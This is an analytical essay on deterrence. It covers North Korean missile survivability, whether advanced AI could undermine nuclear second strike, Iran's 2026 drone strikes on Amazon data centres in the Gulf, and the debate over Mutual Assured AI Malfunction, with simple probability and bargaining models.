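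North Korea has made its missiles quicker to launch and harder to track. The Pukkuksong-2, tested in 2017, burns solid fuel and rides on a tracked vehicle. RANE's *North Korea Cultivates Ultimate Deterrence* (2017) explains that solid fuel shortens the time to launch, while tracks let the vehicle leave the road. An analysis that covers only roads is therefore less reliable. North Korea has also fired a missile from a train, although Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* notes that railway routes are fixed and so more predictable. CSIS (2024) found five years of changes at many of the missile bases and interpreted them as part of an effort to improve readiness.

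South Korea, like the United States, now hunts for North Korea's missiles. It has no nuclear weapons, but it has built a system called Kill Chain to detect an imminent launch and destroy the missiles first with conventional weapons. Bowers and Hiim, writing in 2020, report that Seoul planned to spend about $28 billion between 2020 and 2024 on Kill Chain, missile defence and retaliation against the North's leaders, compared with $7 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020. They also found that North Korea was already designing around the system, which forces South Korea to keep making expensive adjustments.

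### The odds for twenty missiles

Suppose a state has 20 nuclear missiles, and each has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack. If their fates are independent, the chance that the attacker destroys all 20 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 percent. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent.

The attacker would destroy 18 missiles on average and still probably face retaliation. If better sensors reduce each missile's chance to 1 percent, the result is

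1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent.

The state would then need about 210 missiles to get back to 88 percent. In the earlier French example, where the damage was six times the gain, 18 percent would only just deter, and only if the leader was certain to fire the surviving missile and it got through.

Treating each missile's survival as independent is generous to North Korea. The assumption roughly holds when an attacker finds each missile by a separate piece of luck, such as a careless radio call in one valley or a break in the clouds over another, but not when a single network watches everything. If a network finds all 20 missiles 90 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, each missile still has a 10 percent chance of surviving, and two still survive on average. But the missiles now either all survive or are all destroyed, so the chance that any survives drops from 88 percent to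 10 percent, and building 200 missiles would not raise it.

Variety would help more than numbers in that case. If half the missiles were at sea, and the attacker needed a second network to find them that was just as reliable but failed independently of the first, the chance that some missiles survived would rise to 19 percent. Press recommends variety for this reason, and suggests that a country with advanced technology and a limited budget combine mobile missiles, aircraft in hardened shelters and submarines with nuclear cruise missiles. North Korea would struggle to pay for all three.

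Strategists disagree about how well a low chance of retaliation deters an attack. Optimists, like Gallois, think it can be enough. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on a desperate leader in the middle of a war. Press observes that nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when planning their forces. China was the exception for years, but has since begun building a force that could be sure of retaliating.

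There is some historical support for the optimists. Ludvik points out that strong states have considered disarming small nuclear powers several times, but no such crisis has ended in a strike. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. Seoul, for example, is close enough to the border for North Korea to bombard it without nuclear weapons, a threat that better sensors would not remove.

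### Whether advanced AI could end the second strike

In 2018 a report by RAND, an American research organisation, warned that even AI that is not very powerful might upset deterrence. According to Government Executive (2018), even a modest improvement in combining data about a country's missiles could lead that country to build more weapons or consider striking first. The argument has since shifted to much more powerful systems, namely superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform most tasks at least as well as people.

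Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Pimpale sees the obstacles so far as more economic than physical. The attacker would have to destroy almost every silo, mobile launcher and missile submarine, which takes an enormous number of sensors and weapons. AI that speeds up research could make it practical to design and build them. An attacker might also leave some missiles intact but cut the communications that carry the launch order, and use better missile defences to stop any that were fired.

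Fearon makes the opposite case. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and crews, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. Some information is unavailable. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a truck's next hiding place, no computer can predict the choice, though a sensor might still spot the truck when it moves. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too complex for any computer.

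A strike that depends on many steps can fail even if each step is very reliable. If 1,000 independent steps must all go right and each is 99.9 percent reliable, the strike succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent each, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. In effect, Pimpale argues that AI and money could supply the extra reliability, or enough spare sensors and weapons to make individual failures harmless. Fearon replies that the attacker could not know it had reached the higher figure, because it can't test the whole system. A cautious leader would find that persuasive, but one who expected to lose a war anyway might not.

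The defender can also make the search harder by using decoys. Twenty launchers among 180 convincing decoys would give the attacker 200 targets. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, and a weaker state could do the same. Press counters that AI is good at picking out faint patterns in noise and will improve with more data. He says even sceptics concede that AI will make governments less confident that their forces would survive.

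Sensors are vulnerable as well. *North Korea's Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities* (Arterburn, 2020) lists GPS jamming, false communications signals and cyberattacks among the operations North Korea can mount. Jamming would interfere with drones and many conventional weapons, but it would do less against American nuclear missiles, which don't rely on outside signals for guidance.

Fearon suggests that if hiding on land failed, a state could place weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. It could also disconnect its command system from outside networks to protect it from hackers. Several of his suggestions depend on the state being technologically sophisticated, and all of them take time. His conclusion covers countries with "well-postured nuclear forces", which a poor state might be unable to maintain. Lieber and Press expected strong states to keep their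 arsenals secure while weaker ones struggled. North Korea has a small territory and few kinds of launcher, so it is a harder test for Fearon's argument than Russia or China.

A country could cause a war by seeming close to being able to disarm its rival, even if it never gains that ability. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. Leaders who fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them might launch a preventive attack. The weaker side may be unable to check whether that fear is justified. According to Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its submarines were.

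Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction, which they discussed on an 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. According to their interviewer, Rodriguez, they argue that AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even if it never undermines deterrence, because it could drive arms races, encourage riskier deployments and leave leaders very little time to respond.

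### What remains when hiding fails

A state that doubts its hiding places can build more missiles. This works against an attacker that finds them one at a time, but each added missile also brings another crew, another convoy and another warhead that could be lost. If each weapon had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the yearly risk of at least one accident would be about 0.2 percent with 20 weapons and about 2 percent with 210. The rival is also likely to buy more sensors and interceptors in response.

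It can instead launch on warning, firing after its sensors indicate an incoming attack but before the attack lands. The missiles then only need to survive until they launch, and solid fuel makes a quick launch easier. The danger is a false alarm. Suppose that in a given year the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a convincing false alarm is 1 in 50. Even if the system detected every real attack, only about 5 percent of alarms would be genuine. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that several American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

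Using AI to interpret the warning could save minutes, but it might make an officer less likely to question the warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. Press thinks states can avoid launch on warning by keeping a varied force, since a government that expects some weapons to survive can wait, though this advice is least useful to a state with one kind of launcher.

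South Korea's plans include strikes on the North's leaders and military headquarters, which could kill the only person able to order a missile launch. To guard against this, the North's leader can delegate authority to field commanders to fire if they lose contact. Bowers and Hiim warn that this increases the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. A commander who lost contact would have to decide whether the cause was a bombing or a broken cable, perhaps with enemy aircraft overhead. Bowers and Hiim also argue that threatening the leaders personally makes the danger worse, because it leaves them little reason for restraint.

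With automatic retaliation, nobody has to decide to strike back during the attack. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The wording leaves open whether a machine would fire or officers would carry out standing orders. Either way, the threat is more believable because it no longer depends on whether Kim Jong Un survives or keeps his nerve. But a conventional strike on a headquarters, or a fault that resembled one, could also start a nuclear war that no leader had chosen.

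The stronger side can reduce these dangers by giving up some of its ability to disarm the weaker one. Lieber and Press recommended the opposite in 2017, urging the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and arguing that these could deter wars and limit the damage if one came. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton partly blames the American practice of targeting opponents' nuclear forces for the growing risk of escalation and a new arms race. Even if Washington stopped this targeting, North Korea would have trouble confirming it, because the satellites and precise conventional weapons that can hunt its missiles also serve in ordinary war.

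## Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026

Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. It could not defeat either country's forces, so it fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American bases. In early March, its drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider of cloud computing.

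### What Iran hit

On 1 March, 404 Media reported, Amazon said that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, causing sparks and a fire. By 3 March, in a statement reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), the company said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles struck all three. Amazon's version is probably more accurate, because the company had staff on the ground and, having admitted two direct hits, had little to gain by denying a third.

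Accounts of the timing differ too. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, places all the strikes on the morning of 1 March, with those in the UAE before sunrise. But 4.30 a.m. Pacific time is 4.30 p.m. in the UAE, and Amazon's log for Bahrain begins about 17 hours later, just before 9 a.m. local time on 2 March.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how it supported enemy military and intelligence work. A week later, nobody had independently verified this and it was unclear whether the damage was deliberate, according to Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire* (2026). RUSI thought it highly likely that Iran had hit the UAE sites deliberately, because its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. The evidence is weaker for Bahrain, where a near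 miss could have come from a drone aimed at something else.

The threats came after the first strikes. Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On 23 March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain for the second time that month, according to The National (2026). Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) noted that Amazon did not confirm whether its buildings had been hit. Iran also warned that it could target American companies operating in the Gulf. Days later, its Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

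In April, Iran's armed forces threatened a much larger target, Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for $30 billion. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes an Iranian video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted. The plans called for a campus of 26 square kilometres, and even a country far behind in AI can easily find a building site that large in commercial satellite images.

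### What stopped working

Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three physically separate "availability zones" so that one can take over if another fails. The strikes in the UAE disabled two of the three zones there, and the strike near the Bahrain site disabled one zone. Rented servers, file storage and databases failed or became unreliable. According to Kahn, the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) nevertheless called the early disruption localised and limited compared with Amazon's past software failures, which had caused outages worldwide.

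The zones could not back each other up because the strikes disabled two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that they are meant to cover for each other in a local failure, such as a fire or a power cut. Amazon keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. This also leaves them all exposed to the same air raid, much as a single sensor network could reveal all of North Korea's missiles at once.

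Amazon at first expected the Bahrain repairs to take at least a day. On 30 April it said that neither its Bahrain region nor its UAE region could yet support customers' applications, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In September it was still unable to restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had permanently lost data. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

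Some online trackers give a misleading end date for the outage. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a database company that rents Amazon's servers, marks the incident "resolved" on 3 September. But according to the same entry, the outage was continuing and the company marked it resolved only to tidy its status page.

Most customers could move their work elsewhere, which limited the harm to them. Amazon said most customers in its Bahrain cloud region had moved before it became unavailable in April. Careem, a Dubai company, moved its systems overnight, according to daily.dev, a news aggregator summarising a report by Ars Technica. Amazon had waived an estimated $150 million in charges after two months, according to the same summary. That estimate does not include the cost of repairs.

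Nobody has shown that the strikes affected any military work. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence functions, but Kahn wrote that it was not known whether the strikes had disrupted any of this. RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these data centres.

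This also bears on whether the strikes were lawful. RUSI explains that an attacker may hit a building that serves both civilians and an enemy's military if, among other conditions, the military benefit exceeds the civilian harm. Iran could hardly have compared the two, because cloud companies do not publish where they keep each client's work. RUSI adds that the United States and Israel had also attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, including digital infrastructure.

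### Cheap drones and expensive buildings

A state that cannot beat its opponent's army can still make fighting more damaging for its opponent by hitting targets that are valuable, immovable and poorly defended. The best targets may be on the territory of the opponent's partners, where they are closer and an attack is less likely to provoke the opponent's full retaliation. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reported that Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations read the strikes as a message that Iran had many ways to make direct conflict more damaging. Gulf governments had spent years presenting their countries as safe places to invest, so the strikes could harm their reputations as well as destroy buildings.

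Data centres suit this strategy. AP notes that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders and cannot stop missiles. Data centres also depend on cooling units and generators that often stand in the open, and even undamaged servers cannot run without cooling. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow who has written on AI and nuclear deterrence, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

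Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East if a $5,000 drone could destroy it. The comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because most drones do not reach their targets and a single hit rarely destroys a whole complex.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, published by the Middle East Institute, gives figures for a better estimate. By 6 May, Iran had launched 5,208 drones, of which 253, or about 5 percent, hit something. At $5,000 per drone, Iran spent about $100,000 on drones for every hit. Even if the drones cost ten times as much, each hit would have cost Iran about $1 million. Soliman puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, so a modest 50-megawatt site would cost about $2 billion. A hit that destroyed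 only 1 percent of the site's value would cost its owner about $20 million, not counting lost business.

Soliman concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible", since about 95 percent of the drones and 93 percent of the ballistic missiles did not hit anything. But an attacker can keep sending drones. If each drone has an independent 4.9 percent chance of getting through, 14 drones give an even chance of at least one hit and 47 give a 90 percent chance. Those 47 would cost $235,000 at Dominguez's price. Air defences placed around a data centre should do better than the national average, but they need their own interceptors, and RUSI thought one of Iran's aims was to use up the other side's interceptors.

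This comparison does not show whether the United States would change its behaviour. Amazon, its customers and the Gulf states bore most of the damage, and none of them had decided to attack Iran. In Gallois's terms, what matters for deterrence is damage that the attacking government cares about. Washington had some reason to care, since Gulf money was helping to pay for American AI and RUSI noted that technology companies drive the American stock market. Still, $2 billion of damage in Abu Dhabi probably mattered less to an American president than the same damage in Virginia would have.

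### Whether the strikes worked

RUSI's and Soliman's accounts of the strikes can both be right, because RUSI addressed only Iran's aim, while Soliman also judged whether the strikes worked. Writing soon after the attacks, RUSI argued that they fitted an effort to re-establish deterrence by asymmetric means, alongside the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which did most of the economic damage. Soliman, writing on 22 May, argued that Iran had wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf's AI projects and had failed, because the region still had government money, cheap energy and a good location.

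Much of the later evidence supports Soliman's view on investment. He reported that the American investor Brookfield would go ahead with a $20 billion data centre partnership in Qatar. In early May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said of American technology, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it." In October, an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished. These statements came from people with a stake in the projects, but construction was continuing.

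On 2 November the Emirati oil company ADNOC, the AI company G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models to plan drilling, transport and sales. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) presents it as another step in the Gulf's AI expansion. The partnership suggests that American companies still wanted Gulf business, but it is weak evidence of whether they were willing to put expensive data centres within range of Iranian drones.

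Soliman's claim that the Gulf would not pull back looks too strong when applied to the larger plan. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was likely to replace the single five-gigawatt campus with a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and sites underground or inside mountains. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, wrote in October that the first phase was going ahead while the rest was still only planned. Soliman himself had found some American cloud companies waiting to see how the war ended.

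Reuters reported that the first phase of the UAE's AI campus is continuing and that the redesign is not final, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) relied on that report but went further, presenting the redesign as a victory for Iran. Iran seems to have made the Gulf's data centres more expensive to build without stopping them, though Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost.

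Any effect on the United States is harder to find. Washington and Tehran later held indirect talks in Doha about frozen funds, the Strait of Hormuz, crisis communication and de-escalation, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. The listed topics did not include data centres. If pressure from Iran brought the Americans to the talks, the closure of the strait is a more likely cause than the damage to Amazon.

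Iran's strikes on data centres in March came too late to deter the war. If Iran had privately threatened the Gulf's data centres before February, the threat had failed to prevent the attack, and otherwise Washington had no such threat to take into account. The strikes were punishment, although punishment during a war can still discourage something worse. Trump threatened Iran's power plants, and Soliman thought Iran would almost certainly respond to such an attack by striking energy facilities in the Gulf. By 22 May that exchange had not happened. Fear of Iranian retaliation may have held Washington back, but so may concern about oil prices or hope of a settlement.

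The strikes may also affect the next crisis, because a rival that once doubted Iran would attack American companies now has less reason to doubt it. Zanon reports that an Iranian official, Rezaei, threatened data centres again if the conflict resumed. But the UAE has responded by making its data centres harder to damage. If dispersal and concrete halved the damage Iran could do, the rival's estimate of the probability of retaliation would have to double to leave the expected damage unchanged.

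### Training sites in the United States and China

None of the reports identifies the damaged Amazon buildings as a site for training frontier AI. They ran ordinary cloud services, which are easier to move than a training run. A bank with a recent backup, for example, can move its website to servers in Europe. A training run needs thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data, and few other sites have enough of them free. Dispersal, the UAE's main remedy, is also less suitable for training because longer distances between chips slow that exchange. A developer that had saved copies of its model elsewhere would lose time and equipment but could resume from the last copy.

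The largest AI sites would also be hard to conceal. Zanon writes that the UAE campus at full capacity could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does. A site that size, whether in the Gulf, Texas or Inner Mongolia, needs power lines and cooling equipment that an attacker can see and hit, even if the chips are inside a mountain.

Iran would find it harder to reach data centres in the United States than in the Gulf. The UAE is just across the Gulf from Iran, which could launch thousands of drones and accept that 95 percent would fail. The American mainland is about 10,000 kilometres away, far beyond the range of those drones. Iran would have to smuggle weapons in or use a cyberattack, and it could not expect to make thousands of attempts. Experts told Axios that American data centres might be vulnerable to physical strikes as well as cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon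 has little spare computing capacity to replace what it lost, but no attack has yet tested this warning. The Gulf strikes provide even less evidence about China, whose data centres Iran had no reason to attack.

Some proposals for deterring superintelligence projects include, as a last resort, attacking a frontier training site in the United States or China. Such a site would be on the soil of a nuclear power, whereas Iran hit American property in countries without nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes therefore do not show whether a weaker state would dare to attack one.

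## Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

A year before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers would come to treat one another's AI projects as targets. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that a state which foresaw this might not try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which whoever attacks first can expect to be destroyed in return.

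MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Its proponents claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and they urge governments to make it more stable. A reader could accept the forecast and still think sabotage is a terrible idea.

### Two reasons to fear a rival's project

A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control could develop new weapons faster than anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still work against it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence as well, leaving every rival at its mercy.

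If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is most likely during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help, and they consider it the default outcome if the recursion runs at full speed. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the people in charge would have little time to notice mistakes.

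Competition could push governments to start a superintelligence project despite the risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing an AI race would accept a risk of at least 10 percent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### From espionage to strikes

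The threatened response is a series of steps, which the paper calls an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage. It could move on to covert sabotage, such as stealing the model or spoiling its training, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Physical strikes on those sites come next, though the paper considers them probably unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, states would attack or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

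Most of this is deterrence by denial, because the attacks are meant to make the project fail. Only the top step is clearly punishment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM depends on acting first, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, whereas MAD depends on retaliation. For the same reason, they think it matters little whether the victim can identify the attacker, since a project likely to fail is a poor investment whoever sabotages it.

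Secret sabotage can delay one project, but it deters the next only if the developer suspects what happened. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for a saboteur. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and carry on.

A state could try to protect its project by building the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees would remain a danger afterwards.

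### Keeping the standoff stable

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states will not fortify their largest data centres. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war.

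Inspections would help separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. An AI inspector might examine the code at a site and report only whether the project complied, without revealing its secrets. States might eventually share off-switches. Under this plan, the standoff would last only until states could verify one another's restraint, rather than for decades.

The need for vulnerability conflicts with the same paper's advice that developers guard their models against theft by terrorists and rogue states. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and have milder options than missiles. But a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to less cautious intruders.

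### A worked example of preventive attack

A simple model shows when fear of a rival's project could lead to war. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of any real dispute. Two states are in conflict over a prize worth 100, of which 20 falls today and 80 later. The weaker side would win a war today with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost it 10. War now is therefore worth

0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

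If the rival's AI project succeeds, the weaker side's chance of winning a war drops to 0.05. A later war over the remaining 80 would then be worth 0.05 × 80 − 10 = −6 to the weaker side. It would do better not to fight, so the rival could ignore its threats and give it nothing. The most the weaker side can get from peace is therefore all of today's 20. That is less than the 30 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

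Both sides would prefer a bargain to war. The rival would win a war now with probability 0.6, so it can expect 60 from fighting, minus its own costs. It could instead offer the weaker side 20 today and 15 later, for a total of 35, and keep 65. But once its project had succeeded, nothing would make the rival hand over the 15. The Baltic states faced the same commitment problem in 1939, except that here the weaker side still has a fair chance of winning a war.

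The answer changes if the project may fail. The weaker side would then keep its 0.4 chance of winning, and its threat of a later war would be worth 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 22. If success is only 50 percent likely, peace is worth

20 + 0.5 × 22 = 31,

and the weaker side waits. It switches to attacking when it thinks success is more than about 55 percent likely.

Loss of control counts towards that threshold because it also leaves the weaker side with nothing later. Suppose the weaker side sees a 40 percent chance that the rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, and a 20 percent chance that the rival builds one and loses control. That leaves a 40 percent chance of neither, so peace is worth 20 + 0.4 × 22 = 28.8, and the weaker side attacks. If the rival could rule out losing control, peace would be worth 20 + 0.6 × 22 = 33.2.

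In the model, sabotage can replace war only if it works fairly well and the victim does not retaliate hard. Suppose the rival is certain to succeed if left alone, and sabotage would reduce its chance to 20 percent. Peace is then worth 37.6 before subtracting the losses from sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage beats war if those losses are less than 7.6. If sabotage only reduces the rival's chance to 50 percent, those losses must be less than 1.

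Losses from a war with a nuclear power would be much greater than 10. If they were 40, a war now would be worth nothing to the weaker side, and it would prefer peace on any terms.

### What leaders believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper by two RAND researchers, examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. Its main finding is that the probability is low in absolute terms, which is consistent with the heavy losses a war would bring. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

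The second finding is that the leading state may also have reason to attack. MAIM is mainly about the trailing state attacking the leader, but the leader has a better chance of winning. If the leader would win now with probability 0.9, but would have only even odds once its rival caught up, then in the model war is worth 80 to it and peace only 50. A weaker country that starts its own project to avoid dependence may therefore provoke the leader to attack.

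All these calculations depend on what leaders believe, which may be wrong. The newsletter Import AI concluded from a later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It described a resulting dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials who learn how much AI might change the world may become more willing to attack, but those who don't will be unprepared.

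*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes the same trade-off. It argues that a race between the United States and China brings three dangers: a rival wins it, it causes a war, or humans lose control of the AI. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control. The article adds that neither nuclear power would lightly go to war over an activity that looks harmless, but that either might if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

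Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all, at least in public, and think American talk of a race could provoke one. They propose that states share what they learn about making AI safe, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the model, sharing that knowledge could by itself prevent a war. If it reduced the chance of losing control from 20 percent to 5 percent without making the rival more likely to win, the value of peace would rise from 28.8 to 32.1, and the weaker side would wait.

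### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because nobody can mistake a missile attack for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such line. A state could approach superintelligence through what strategists call salami slicing, taking many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

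*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views, makes a more detailed case. It lists seven conditions for deterrence, the first three of which concern the red line. The rival must have to cross the line to do what is forbidden, the other side must be able to see it cross, and both must understand where the line is. A line at advanced research ability is hard to draw, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. Developers can also add abilities after training that they did not foresee.

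Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or property unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a larger scale.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that a threat need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Early, mild sabotage could also show a rival where the line is.

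They are right that vague threats can deter, although the survival of the American power grid is weak evidence, since nobody may have wanted to attack it. The comparison also overlooks that a country knows when its power has gone out, while the start of a recursion would be less clear because it would grow out of work that AI systems already share with people. Rendall and colleagues think the important role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. If a recursion made research ten times faster, a government that took six weeks to confirm a report and reach a decision would face a project that had advanced by more than a year's ordinary progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that detecting a recursion from abroad is itself difficult.

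Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This would make deterrence more workable, but it would also rule out some ordinary uses of AI and require states to threaten force over activities that nearly everyone now regards as legitimate business.

### Sabotage that only delays

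Sabotage may not stop a determined developer. Abecassis notes that developers watch training closely, so they could catch tampering early and resume from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. He has yet to see even physical strikes halt AI development in these games, though he admits that the sample is small.

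Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project. Giving in would leave the state roughly as badly off as losing the project to sabotage, so it may as well try.

If a superintelligence project costs 1 unit and success is worth 100, a state gains on average by trying even if sabotage works 95 percent of the time, because a 5 percent chance of 100 is worth 5. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it worked more than 99 percent of the time. A less reliable threat would have to include some further harm, so Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, with a higher risk of war. He allows that leaders who dislike risk might still hold back from a project that would probably fail.

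Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. A rival under threat has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose slower, less dangerous methods if those attract less sabotage. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, others learn that its intentions are hostile. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way of buying time, but much of the original comparison with MAD no longer holds, because MAD is supposed to prevent a nuclear attack altogether.

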